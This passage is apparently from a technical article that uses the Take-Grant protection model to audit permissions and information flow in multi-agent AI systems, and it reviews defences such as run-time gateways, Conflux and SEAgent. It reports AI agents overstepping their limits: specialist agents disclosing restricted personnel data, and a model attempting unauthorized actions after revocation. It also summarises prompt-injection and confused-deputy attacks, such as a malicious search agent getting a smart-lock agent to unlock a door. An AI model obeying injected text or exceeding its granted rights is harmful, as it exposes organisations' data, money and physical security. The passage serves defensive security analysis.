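| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

Can-share compares only which outcomes are reachable, so it would show almost no difference between Codex's permission modes. In Ask mode, 597 outcomes were reachable, compared with 599 in Full Access. But in Ask mode the agent could bring about only 318 of them (53%) alone, and the other 279 also needed the user's approval. Auto mode required approval for the same number, but from a reviewing model. In Full Access, the agent could bring about all 599 alone.

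OpenCode has a Plan mode for preparing work and a Build mode for carrying it out. Plan restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing, but the same 537 outcomes were reachable in both modes, and each needed only one participant. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, which removes command-line access, had a much larger effect, leaving only 76 outcomes reachable.

Gemini CLI's model review left the reachable outcomes unchanged but raised the number of participants needed by nearly one on average. That figure may overstate the protection, because Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however carefully it reviews. They also note that people accept most permission prompts. They measured what was possible in particular versions of the products, so their results don't show how likely any outcome was. If they missed a route, more outcomes may be reachable than they found, or fewer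 participants may be needed.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether sub-agents had less authority than the agents that started them. Codex's sub-agents inherit the main agent's permissions and approval settings, so each can do alone whatever the main agent can do alone. OpenCode's Explore agent, which is meant for looking through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes without help. Gemini CLI restricted some sub-agents much more. Its Investigator could bring about only outcomes that involved reading, and its CLI Help agent couldn't bring about any of the 599.

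## Information and instructions that travel without any right moving

Can-share tests whether a right can move, but an agent can leak data or do damage while every right stays where it is. Suppose agent A may read a company's private records, K, and write to an outbox, O, which an outsider, X, may read. The graph has three edges:

- A holds r over K.
- A holds w over O.
- X holds r over O.

Nobody holds a take or grant right, so X can never gain the right to read K, and can-share is false. But A can copy the records into O, and X can read them there. Each step uses a right that the company deliberately gave its holder.

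In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1994) argued that information flow is in many ways more important than access rights, because many security policies aim to stop the release of information itself. Take-Grant has a second set of rules for tracing information flow.

### Four rules for information

Bishop and Snyder introduced these four rules in 1979. Each adds an implicit read edge from a vertex x to a vertex z, which means information can flow from z to x. An implicit edge isn't a permission, so nobody can take or grant it, but it can stand in for an ordinary r edge when someone applies another of the rules.

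| Rule | What must already hold | Which vertices must be subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x holds r over y, and z holds w over y | x and z | z leaves a letter in mailbox y, and x reads it |
| Pass | y holds w over x, and y holds r over z | y | y copies file z into file x |
| Spy | x holds r over y, and y holds r over z | x and y | x looks over y's shoulder while y reads z |
| Find | y holds w over x, and z holds w over y | y and z | z sends y a note, and y copies it into x |

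Two steps derive the leak through the outbox:

1. Post: X reads O and A writes to O, so X gains an implicit read edge to A.
2. Spy: X now reads A, and A reads K, so X gains an implicit read edge to K.

Applying the pass rule first, to reflect A copying K into O, would give O an implicit read edge to K. X could not then use the spy rule through O, because O is an object.

Can-know(x, y, G₀) is true if some sequence of rules, drawn from all eight, produces an edge from x to y labelled r or an edge from y to x labelled w. An ordinary edge counts only if it starts at a subject, because objects can't read or write.

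As with can-share, a theorem gives conditions that can be checked on the original graph, without searching for a sequence of rule applications. The theorem uses connections, which are paths along which information can travel from one subject, b, to another, a. A connection need not contain any take edges.

| Form of the path from a to b | Why information can reach a |
|---|---|
| t→ repeated, then r→ | a can acquire the right to read b |
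| w←, then t← repeated | b can acquire the right to write to a |
| t→ repeated, then r→, then w←, then t← repeated | a can acquire the right to read some vertex that b can acquire the right to write to |

Can-know(x, y, G₀) is true if and only if there is a sequence of subjects that meets these conditions:

- The first subject is x, or it can reach x by a path of zero or more t→ edges and then a w→ edge.
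- The last subject is y, or it can reach y by a path of zero or more t→ edges and then an r→ edge.
- A bridge or a connection leads from each subject to the next.

Bridges count because two subjects that can exchange rights can also set up a shared buffer and pass information through it. In the outbox example, the sequence is X, A. The path from X through O to A is labelled r→ w←, which is a connection, and A reads K directly. Bishop's 1988 report shows that a program can check these conditions in linear time.

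The same report describes a capability as a special piece of information that can travel along fewer paths than ordinary information. Bearer credentials mostly remove this difference. If K contained a working database key, the path from X through O to A would become a bridge, as with the shared store, and X could also gain the key's rights.

Can-know assumes that everyone cooperates. Its counterpart for theft is can-snoop, which Bishop defines in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*. Can-snoop is true if x can learn y's contents without help from anyone who has a direct right to read y. It is false for the outbox, because A reads K directly and has to pass the contents on. It would be true if A instead read K with a token stored in a file. Like can-steal, can-snoop depends on where the company keeps the credential, even when the leak is the same.

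### The confused deputy in the graph

Information can also cause harm when it reaches a more powerful agent. Suppose a low-privilege agent, L, can add jobs to a queue, J. A more powerful agent, H, reads J and can write to a payment ledger, Z. L can't gain the right to write to Z, but it can write a job that leads H to make a payment. H is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Can-know(Z, L) is true, again in two steps:

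1. Post: H reads J and L writes to J, so H gains an implicit read edge to L.
2. Pass: H writes to Z and now reads L, so Z gains an implicit read edge to L.

An auditor can read this answer as "L can influence Z". If the graph is complete and no information can get from L to Z, then nothing L writes can change what happens to Z. This works only if the auditor treats every right with an outside effect, such as issuing a refund or unlocking a door, as a kind of write.

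*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates such an attack in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart lock agent to open the front door before every search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking the door, but the lock agent does, and it carries out the request. The attack also worked when the search agent was not malicious and the instruction came from a web page it had retrieved.

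The text doesn't have to contain an instruction to the agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it. If the search returns a fake guide, the agent may run an attacker's script while doing what the user asked. Can-know also flags this case, because it depends only on the path and not on the wording.

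### Why almost every answer is "yes"

In ordinary software, a programmer can often show that a particular input never affects a particular output. Kim and colleagues point out that this is much harder for a language model, because every token in its context may contribute to its next action and the size of each contribution is hard to measure. An auditor must therefore assume that anything an agent reads can affect any of its later actions.

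The timetable company shows how quickly this spreads, even after the repair to its configuration folder, F. The audit left out some edges that don't matter for can-share. The triage agent T reads the queue of public problem reports, Q, and writes instructions to the coding agent C. The deployment agent D reads ordinary settings in F as well as credentials. With these edges added, can-know(P, Q) is true for the production database P:

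1. D takes (w to P) from the vault.
2. Post: D reads F and C writes to F, so D gains an implicit read edge to C.
3. Post: D reads C and T writes to C, so D gains an implicit read edge to T.
4. Spy: D reads T and T reads Q, so D gains an implicit read edge to Q.
5. Pass: D writes to P and reads Q, so P gains an implicit read edge to Q.

Strangers' reports might therefore affect the published timetables and the reporting agent R's weekly emails, since R reads F too. But the company set up these agents so that public reports would lead to changes in its software, and a "yes" doesn't distinguish this intended influence from the dangerous kind. It also doesn't measure how much can get through. The filter on F lets C write only a few narrow settings, which leaves little room for an instruction to D, but the edge is labelled w with or without the filter.

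When twenty agents read and write one message board, can-know is true for all 380 ordered pairs of agents. According to Bishop, making it false for every pair would require that no bridge or connection join any two subjects. No agent could then read anything that another agent writes, which would rule out most multi-agent systems.

Narrower questions are more useful, such as whether text from the public web can reach the tool that issues refunds. *AgentFlow* (2026) applies this kind of advance test to source code by building a graph of an agent program's prompts, tools, memory and hand-offs, then looking for paths from prompts to risky tools. It found 238 such risks in 5,399 real programs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) instead ranks the channels by severity, using an influence graph built from permissions.

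A company can also redesign the agents to reduce the number of paths. Kim and colleagues split an agent into a trusted part and an untrusted part with restricted privileges. The trusted part receives a placeholder instead of untrusted text, and guardrails run a check before that text is used in a sensitive action. In their tests, attacks no longer succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A combined score for completing tasks and resisting attacks doubled from 28% to 56%, so the redesigned agents still fell short on nearly half the tasks.

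### Forbidding combinations of actions

A company could prevent the outbox leak by never giving one agent both the right to read private files and the right to send messages, but many useful agents need both. *ClawLess* (2026) notes that a fixed ban would restrict agents unnecessarily, so it blocks outgoing connections only after the agent has read a sensitive file. Like the earlier rule about email, this one needs software that tracks the agent as it runs.

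*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) develops this idea into a list of forbidden combinations of actions. A gateway outside the model sorts every tool call into an action type, such as "read" or "send externally", and records which types the agents have used during the session. If the policy forbids sending externally after reading a confidential file, the gateway blocks external messages once any agent in the chain has read such a file. Longer forbidden sequences cover leaks that happen in stages, such as reading a file, copying it to a shared place and then sending it from there. A sub-agent inherits every restriction on its parent and may receive more, as with attenuation.

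Muruaga proves that the gateway prevents every forbidden outcome if three conditions hold. Each forbidden outcome must require a pair of action types on the list, the list must stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must handle requests one at a time.

The evaluation covers 3,154 test instances, some of which overlap. In the most informative part, Muruaga's software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if an attacker controlled the model, so the results don't depend on whether a model falls for an injection. In AgentDojo's four settings, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the gateway and never with it.

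The result depends heavily on the list. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% succeeded. Writing such a list doesn't look like much work, since each setting needed three to nine pairs, but whoever writes it has to think of every outcome that matters.

Combinations are also the wrong tool for many confused deputies, because a deputy may need only one action to do harm. InjecAgent has 510 attacks of this kind, such as an injected instruction to make a payment, and 60.4% still succeeded with the full list. Muruaga adds a check that the action fits the task the user declared at the start. In AgentDojo, with both checks, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation. Most of the attacks that still succeeded created calendar events during tasks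 that already allowed the agent to write to the calendar.

The gateway also blocks legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the agents' task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve it. A real person might be slower or less careful.

### Limiting an action to what every author may do

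Hardy's compiler could act on either its own authority or the user's. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), a design from the University of Oxford, would require both. It allows an action only if every person or agent whose content influenced the action also has permission to perform it. The permissions come from the organization's existing access-control system.

In the Conflux example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. Ava and Ben have both influenced the update, so the agent may make it only if both have permission to update the record. If the report came from an outsider without that permission, Conflux would block the update even if the report contained no prompt injection. Reading more can only reduce what an agent may do, so an agent that needs Ben's report only for a later step should make Ava's other changes before opening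 it.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show why a defence needs information about who wrote a text. If the model receives exactly the same words in two runs, written by an authorized employee in one and by an attacker in the other, a deterministic defence based only on the words must treat both runs alike. It therefore either allows an unauthorized action or blocks an authorized one.

Their proof that no action exceeds any author's permissions rests on five assumptions:

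- Every action with an outside effect goes through Conflux.
- The record of who influenced the action is accurate and complete.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one that Conflux checked, under permissions that are still current.
- The list of influences is known and isn't empty.

Accurate records are the hardest to guarantee. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the check misses the attacker. An attacker who controls a message gateway could also deliver one genuine message and withhold another that contradicts it. The agent would then act on a message whose author was recorded correctly, but the attacker would have chosen what it read.

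Vague records make the rule too strict. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three kinds of record on 351 small symbolic cases, of which 208 were tasks an agent could complete safely and 48 were open to attack.

| Whose permissions the check uses | Safe tasks wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases left open |
|---|---|---|
| The requester's only | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the content | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
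| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

These cases involved no language model. The AgentDojo runs of Conflux covered only reading, so they give no evidence about how well it blocks harmful actions or how much useful work it would prevent.

The second problem could be large. Suppose a customer emails to ask for a refund, and an agent reads the email and decides the refund is due. The email has influenced the refund, so Conflux would block the refund unless the customer has permission to cause refunds. If the company gives all customers that permission, the basic rule no longer stops a dishonest customer, and the company has to rely on separate checks of the amount and the account. Payment services would have the same problem. Conflux includes a design for delegating permissions, which might help, but it isn't switched on yet.

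The proof doesn't cover the outbox either. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat sending a message as disclosure, which separate policies govern, and they don't claim to prevent data leaks.

### A specialist that answers too freely

A low-privilege requester can sometimes get restricted data just by asking an agent with access to it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with live models and no attacker. In their set-up, an employee asks an assistant a question, the assistant passes it to a specialist agent that can access more of the records, and the answer comes back through the assistant. The system lists which fields the employee may receive.

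Restricted fields reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. All ten models disclosed something, at rates from 11% to 100%. The specialist could have checked what the requester was allowed to know, but never did. The assistant passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

In the 30 runs about personnel records, no one's pay leaked, but performance ratings leaked in 21, as did information about who was on a performance plan or watch list. The specialists may have used their own sense of what was confidential instead of the company's rules.

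Ma and colleagues then changed the system so that each request included the requester's verified permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted field leaked, and the employee still got an answer every time. This resembles Conflux in that the specialist's wider rights no longer determine what the requester receives. The results are encouraging evidence for this principle, but the test was small and the requests were easy to attribute to one person.

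Can-know would be true for the employee and the records before and after this repair, as long as the specialist keeps its right to read all the records for other requesters. Engineers would have to test the repair by running the system, as Ma and colleagues did.

### Rules over a record of what happened

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAgent, a system that can address both the outbox and the deputy. It uses the graph that tracks what the agents do. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trusted or personal. Agents and databases have similar labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for any path that a rule forbids.

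One rule blocks a path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email. Another blocks a path from an untrusted agent to any tool above the lowest sensitivity level, even through a trusted agent. The second rule stops the smart lock attack.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, including some that planted instructions in a database. The evidence on confused deputies is thinner, with only the smart lock case. In the larger multi-agent test, the researchers measured speed and task success without labelling the tools or enforcing the rules, so it's unclear how often SEAgent would block useful cooperation between agents.

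In a single-agent test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unverified content, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation* suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would fix these two cases, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could exploit the trusted label.

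If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. The rule about personal data names only the email tool, so it wouldn't stop A from copying private records into a shared folder that outsiders can read. The company would have to write another rule for that folder.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes labels that don't need a separate rule for each outlet. A label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and when an agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. Once A has read K, a check on these labels would stop A from writing to any outbox that X can read, because X isn't on the list for K. An agent that reads many documents may end up with a very short list, for the same reason that Conflux allows fewer actions as an agent reads more.

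Some run-time systems also use a language model to build the record. *SafeFlow* (2026) traces paths across agents and applies fixed rules to them, but a model infers the user's intent and reconstructs part of the context. The same events can therefore produce different graphs, and perhaps different decisions, on different runs.

### Testing in advance and checking at run time

The methods cover different parts of the problem and depend on different things being right.

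| Method | The outbox leak | The confused deputy | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can-share | Misses it | Misses it | Every take and grant edge |
| Can-know | Flags it | Flags it | Every edge, including all reads and writes |
| Muruaga's gateway | Blocks it if the pair is on the list | Blocks it if the action doesn't fit the declared task | The list, the action types and the declared task |
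| Conflux | Leaves it to separate policies | Blocks it if an author lacks permission | The record of who influenced each action |
| SEAgent | Blocks it if a rule matches | Blocks it if a rule matches | The labels and the rules |

A "no" from can-know covers everything the agents could do, in any order and over any length of time. The run-time systems' guarantees are narrower. For example, Muruaga's gateway keeps its record for only one session, so it let through a test attack that read the data in one session and sent it in another. Can-know would flag this attack, because nothing in the graph expires between sessions.

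Can-know would also flag the attacker's message gateway that defeats Conflux. The auditor would draw the gateway as a subject that reads and writes messages, so it would be on the path to the agent's actions even though it composes none of them.

Run-time checks can let most ordinary work continue because they allow or block each action based on what the agent has actually read. An agent that could have opened the private records but didn't can still send its email. The checks also have to cover every way the agent can act. If an agent can reach the network from a command line without going through the gateway, the gateway's rules don't apply there.

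These strengths suggest using the tests together. The auditor can run can-know on the few outcomes that would do the most damage and list the paths that lead to them. Each path shows where a run-time check would be needed. In the outbox example, the check would have to cover A's write to O, which a check on email alone would miss.

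## Sub-agents, revocation and conditional permissions

A protection graph shows a system's permissions at one moment. Afterwards, agents start sub-agents, administrators withdraw rights and tokens expire. Many permissions also apply only up to a spending limit or with someone's approval. A negative can-share result would be of little use if any of these could invalidate it.

### Sub-agents that don't exist yet

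Although a Take-Grant graph lists a fixed set of subjects, the can-share search allows for unlimited creation, so it covers an agent that starts hundreds of sub-agents in an afternoon. A new vertex starts with no rights, so a sub-agent can gain a right over an existing database only if somebody passes the right on. After the timetable company repairs its configuration folder, F, the triage agent T could start a thousand sub-agents, and each of them a thousand more, but this would not help T or any sub-agent gain a right over the production database, P.

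Some platforms break the create rule by giving a new sub-agent a role with rights its creator lacks. Suppose the repaired company lets the coding agent C start a "hotfix" sub-agent, H, for urgent repairs, and the platform gives every hotfix agent access to the credential vault, V. A graph of the four agents' own permissions has no path from C to V, so can-share is false for T. In the real system, C can gain write access to P in three steps:

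1. C starts H, and the platform gives H the right t over V.
2. C takes (t to V) from H.
3. C takes (w to P) from V.

C can then pass the right to T, as in the last four steps of the ten-step witness. Step 1 isn't a create step, because H arrives with a right over something that already existed, so the graph doesn't show this route.

The auditor can repair the graph by drawing the role as an object, M, as in the translation rules. M is a template for new hotfix agents. It holds t over V, and C holds t over M. The path from C through M to V is a terminal span, so can-share now gives "yes" for T.

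This repair can't miss a leak, because ordinary Take-Grant steps can reproduce what the platform does. C creates H with take and grant rights over it, takes the template's rights from M and grants them to H. The repair doesn't cause false alarms either, as long as C holds take over its sub-agents, because C could get any right it takes from M by starting a sub-agent and taking the right from that instead.

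The template may overstate how far rights can spread if C can only send H a task and read the answer. In that case, the auditor could draw one permanent copy of H with the template's rights and give C only a "call" right over it. This assumes that H uses its keys on C's behalf without ever revealing them, which is hard to justify when H runs on a language model.

Templates also cover sub-agents that start further sub-agents. If a planner may start workers and a worker may start planners, each role's template holds the take right over the other's. The search still visits each template at most twice, however long the chain of sub-agents grows.

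A platform can also break the create rule by giving existing agents rights over everything new. Suppose the deployment agent, D, may load credentials from every project folder, including folders that don't exist yet. T creates a project folder containing an upload key for a private online folder. D loads the upload key, fetches the production key from V and uploads it to the private folder. Nothing connected T to D before T created the project folder.

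Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* describes a more general model than Take-Grant that includes standing permissions of this kind. Its "demand" operation lets every subject of one type obtain a right over every entity of another type, including entities created later. In a Take-Grant graph, the auditor can represent D's permission by adding one sample project folder for each agent. The agent holds t and g over its folder, and D holds t over every sample folder. One folder per agent is enough because more would only repeat the same connection.

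### What revocation leaves behind

The remove rule lets a subject give up only its own rights. Real administrators can also withdraw other parties' rights. The auditor can represent this by deleting edges and running the can-share test again. The result depends on which rights the agents have already copied.

Suppose the company hasn't repaired F, and the agents have completed the first six steps of the ten-step witness. C has opened a private online folder, n, D has uploaded the production key to it, and C has downloaded the key. The company now discovers the leak and makes these changes in order:

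| Change | Can T still gain w over P? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Remove D's t over F | Yes | C already holds w over P and can pass it to T |
| Delete C's copy of the production key | Yes | C can take the key from n again |
| Delete the copy in n | Yes | D still holds the upload key for n and can upload the production key again |
| Cancel the production key and put a new one in V | Yes | D can fetch the new key and upload that |
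| Cancel the upload key for n | No | No bridge joins D to C any more |

Removing D's access to F would have been enough at any time before step 4, when D loaded the upload key. After step 6, T needs help only from C, so the minimum number of conspirators has fallen from three to two. Replacing the production key doesn't work while D can still upload to n. Ending D's ability to upload may be the hardest change, because C opened the folder with an outside service. If the company can't cancel the upload key there, it may have to block D's connections to the service.

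Two papers from September 2026 examine what else can survive a revocation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) focuses mainly on work that an agent has already handed on, such as a queued job, a scheduled task or a reservation with an outside provider. Stopping the agent's process doesn't stop this work, and neither does cancelling the agent's original token if the later steps don't check it. The specifications of MCP and A2A (a protocol that agents use to give one another tasks) treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

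In Take-Grant terms, a queued job that will run with a right is a vertex that still holds that right. An auditor who redraws the graph after a revocation therefore needs to include jobs, timers and derived credentials as well as agents.

Zhu and Wang propose removing this leftover authority in three stages. First, a central ledger retires the old authorization, so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. Each service that can produce an effect then sets up a fence and from then on refuses any request that relies on the retired authorization. Finally, the services account for every job or message they had passed to one another. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate" rather than confirmation that the old authority is gone.

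The paper proves that a positive result is correct under nine assumptions, one of which is that the list of services and channels is complete. It also reports tests of a small implementation on 17 cases, all of which gave the expected result. In the main comparison, an effect was already scheduled before anyone tried to stop it. The effect still went through in both cases that used cancellation alone, and in the one case where the ledger retired the authorization but the service had no fence. In both cases with a fence, the fence stopped it. These tests ran on one machine without any outside provider, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably companies could deploy it.

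However, revocation shouldn't always stop a job. Zhu and Wang give the example of a worker with two independent authorizations. If either is enough alone, the worker may continue under the other after someone retires one of them. If the work needs both, it has to stop.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions isn't enough to determine whether a delegated action should go ahead after a revocation. In the paper's example, an organization lets one agent export data, and that agent passes the permission to a second agent, which schedules an export. The organization then revokes the first agent's permission. The export should go ahead if the organization had also given the second agent permission directly, but not if its only permission came from the first. Each agent's access before the revocation is the same in both cases, so the list can't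 distinguish them.

The number of hidden differences grows quickly. Choi and colleagues consider a chain in which the organization gives a right to agent 1, agent 1 gives it to agent 2, and so on up to agent N. An extra grant that skips one or more agents in the chain changes nobody's access, since everyone already has the right. But after an administrator revokes every other grant to an agent, that agent keeps access only if the extra grant exists. There are N(N−1)/2 possible extra grants, so at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different sets of grants give the same list of who has access. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion.

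In a protection graph, an edge shows that C holds a right, but not who granted it. If revoking one grant automatically cancels others that depended on it, the auditor needs a record of who granted what to work out which edges remain. Without revocation, an exact monitor for N agents needs about N bits for each right. With revocation, it needs about N² bits if dormant grants stay on record, which is still little storage, at roughly 100 bits for ten agents.

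Agents' own notes are a poor substitute for that record. Choi and colleagues gave models 96 pairs of cases with different histories of grants and revocations, and counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both cases correctly. Qwen3.6 answered 94 pairs correctly from an exact record but 57 from its own notes. Gemma 4 answered 88 from the record and 61 from its notes. In a separate test, a gate that checked a trusted record blocked all eight unauthorized actions that Qwen attempted. In a matching run without enforcement, all eight of its unauthorized actions went through.

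### Why a "no" survives conditions

Permissions often come with conditions, such as a maximum amount, an expiry time, a budget or an engineer's approval. Suppose the auditor draws every edge as if its conditions were always met. If conditions can only block steps, a can-share answer of "no" for this graph also holds for the real system.

The proof follows a real run and builds a matching run in the unconditioned graph, which always contains at least the edges of the real system:

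- This is true at the start, because the auditor drew every edge.
- When someone takes, grants or creates in the real system, the rights that the step requires are also in the unconditioned graph. The same step is therefore legal there and adds the same edge.
- When a right expires or someone revokes it, the matching run skips that change. The extra edge can't block a later step, because no Take-Grant rule requires a right to be absent.

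If x gains α over y in the real system, x also gains it in the matching run, so can-share is true. Therefore, if can-share is false, x cannot gain the right under any combination of amounts, times and approvals.

This argument holds even if a blocked agent tries something it wouldn't otherwise have tried, because the proof applies to every possible run, including those that only happen after a block. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, found evidence of such changes in behavior by running 389 AgentDojo cases with and without a small language model that could block tool calls. Twenty-nine attacks succeeded only without this gate, but 22 succeeded only with it, so blocking can lead to new attacks.

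Sandhu leaves revocation out of the schematic model on a stricter condition, the "restoration principle", which requires that someone be able to restore anything that can be revoked. Only a "yes" from can-share depends on this principle, because a witness may need a right that has expired for good.

### Checking a "yes"

A "yes" from can-share can be a false alarm when permissions are conditional. Suppose D in the unrepaired company works behind a network gateway. Once D has fetched a production key, the gateway lets it connect only to P until the release ends and the harness erases D's copy of the key. In both the ten-step and seven-step witnesses, D uploads the production key to a private folder. The gateway blocks that upload, but can-share still gives "yes".

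The auditor can't dismiss this answer yet, because D could upload its credential for V before fetching any production key. The first four steps of the seven-step witness give D the upload key for T's private folder, m. The agents then need three more steps:

1. D grants (t to V) to m.
2. T takes (t to V) from m.
3. T takes (w to P) from V.

The gateway never intervenes, because D doesn't fetch a production key. If V also accepts requests only from D's machine, the last step fails and no route remains, so the "yes" is a false alarm.

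Each kind of condition calls for a different check:

| Condition | What to check in the witness |
|---|---|
| Limit on each payment | Whether the agents can make many small payments |
| Expiry time | Whether they can finish in time or renew the token |
| Budget | Whether a new sub-agent gets a budget of its own |
| Human approval | Whether the request would look unusual to the person who approves it |

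If every agent may make 20 paid calls and can start any number of sub-agents with the same allowance, the budget doesn't limit the total number of calls. To limit it, the company would need to make sub-agents draw on their parent's budget.

### When conditions do more than block

The proof fails if a condition can lead to a right that the auditor didn't draw. The most serious case is a policy that agents can change. If C can edit the file that contains its spending limit, raising the limit doesn't affect the answer, because the auditor already ignored it. But if the same file assigns roles, C could give itself a role that the graph doesn't connect to C, so the auditor has to give C the take right over every role the file can assign. If C could change the platform's code and invent new kinds of permission, no fixed graph would cover everything it could do.

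Approval can also create access. For example, some systems might issue a temporary administrator token when an engineer approves an urgent repair. The auditor should include that token in the graph from the start and give the agent the take right (t) over it, as if the engineer had already approved the repair.

Some rules give an agent access because a right is missing. For example, a harness might use an administrator's key whenever an agent's own token has expired. The proof omits expiry on the assumption that it only removes access, but here it also adds access. The auditor should therefore include the fallback key in the graph from the start.

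Deleting an agent can also transfer rights. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, by Li and Tripunitara, analyses a model in which anyone who deletes a subject they own inherits everything that subject owned. In an agent system with this rule, a parent could gain a sub-agent's files by shutting it down. A parent with the take right over its sub-agent could have taken those rights anyway, so the deletion changes the can-share result only when the parent lacks that right.

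### Where exact answers stay computable

A test that avoids all false alarms has to take the conditions into account, which can make it slow or even impossible. Ammann and Sandhu (1994), in *One-Representative Safety Analysis in the Non-Monotonic Transform Model*, describe the safety question as computationally intractable in general, even for many models in which rights only accumulate.

Sandhu's schematic model keeps the question manageable by giving every subject and object a permanent type. A right can pass from one subject to another only if a link joins them and a filter for their two types allows that kind of right. Take-Grant is the special case in which the filters allow everything.

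For the timetable company, a filter could let C add credentials for outside services to F but not upload keys for storage folders. D could then never load the upload key for C's or T's private folder, so the exact answer for T would be "no". C could still add new services without waiting for an engineer, but the company would have to make sure that none of them could also be used as storage.

The schematic model also specifies which types of subject may create which others and what rights the creator and child each receive. A child of a different type can be more powerful than its creator, as in Sandhu's example of a user who creates a system manager to experiment with in isolation. The model therefore covers sub-agents with powerful roles without templates.

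Sandhu proved that an exact test exists if creation is acyclic and attenuating. Acyclic means that if planners can start workers, directly or through other types, workers can't start planners. A type may create more of its own type, but that kind of creation must be attenuating:

- The child starts with no right that its parent doesn't also receive.
- If the parent receives a right over the child, it also receives that right over itself.

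To run the test, a program first has every existing subject create one child of each type it is allowed to create, except its own. Each child then does the same, and the process ends because there are no cycles. One child per type is enough because its siblings would start with the same rights and follow the same rules. If a subject can create children of its own type, it can stand in for all of them. The program then copies rights wherever the links and filters allow until nothing changes.

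UC Davis points out that Take-Grant's create rule isn't attenuating, because it gives a parent t and g over its child but not over itself. Sandhu avoids this by using one type for the original subjects and another for the subjects they create.

In the 1980s, Sandhu expected that most, if not all, practical systems could meet both requirements. Agent systems in which planners and workers start each other may be exceptions. Sandhu (1992) proved in *Undecidability of Safety for the Schematic Protection Model with Cyclic Creates* that no general test for safety exists once creation can be cyclic. Take-Grant templates avoid this problem by leaving out the filters. Since filters only block steps, a right that cannot be shared in the simpler graph cannot be shared in the full system either, but leaving them out may cause false alarms.

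Ownership is another case where an exact test can prevent false alarms. Drawing a grant edge from a document's owner to every colleague would put a whole company in one island. Li and Tripunitara instead analyse an early model by Graham and Denning, in which owners control access to their own objects. They allow the user to name trusted subjects, who never start any change. If a subject doesn't yet have a right over an existing object, their algorithm looks for two ways it could obtain one:

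- An untrusted subject holds the right in a form that it may pass on.
- An untrusted subject owns the object, or owns its owner, or is further up that chain.

The chain matters because the deletion rule lets an agent's owner delete it and inherit its documents. With this test, one person's ability to share a document doesn't make everyone's other rights available too.

Li and Tripunitara also repeat an earlier criticism of Harrison and colleagues' advice to delete trusted subjects before testing. Even if a trusted subject never starts a change, others could use it as an intermediary. The timetable audit left out the company's engineers, which is safe only if no agent can take rights from them or grant rights to them. If one agent can put keys in an engineer's credential store and another can read them there, the store has to stay in the graph.

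Budgets are harder to handle exactly. Ray studies whether a policy for agents can ever forbid anything, a basic check for mistakes in the policy. No algorithm can answer this for every policy that can raise, lower and test for zero two counters. Such counters might represent two accounts that agents can spend from and top up, with rules that apply only when an account is empty. Ray's proof uses the fact that a machine with two such counters can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that could determine whether these policies ever forbid an action could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

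The problem becomes decidable if counters can only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Once a counter passes the largest number in any rule, further increases make no difference, so a program can treat all higher values as the same. These conditions cover limits on total payments to each recipient, daily quotas with a trusted clock, and rules against sending anything after a user revokes access. When each recipient has a separate limit, the program can check recipients one at a time, because the rules for one can't depend on another's total.

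Policies can lose this advantage if they compare two counters. For example, one counter might record money spent and another money refunded. Both only go up, but their difference is a balance that can rise and fall.

Rajkumar and Sandhu discuss a usage control model, in which access depends on attributes that can change. If those attributes can take infinitely many values without restriction, safety is undecidable even when nobody can create new objects.

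| System | Question | Cost of an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Take-Grant with templates | Can x gain the right? | Linear time |
| Graham and Denning's ownership model | Can x gain the right? | At worst, cubic time |
| Sandhu's model with acyclic, attenuating creation | Can x gain the right? | Polynomial in the number of initial subjects, but at worst exponential in the number of types |
| Sandhu's model with cyclic creation | Can x gain the right? | No general test |
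| Ray's policies with counters that only rise | Can the policy ever forbid anything? | A polynomial amount of memory, though possibly exponential time |
| Ray's policies with two counters that rise, fall and test for zero | Can the policy ever forbid anything? | No general test |

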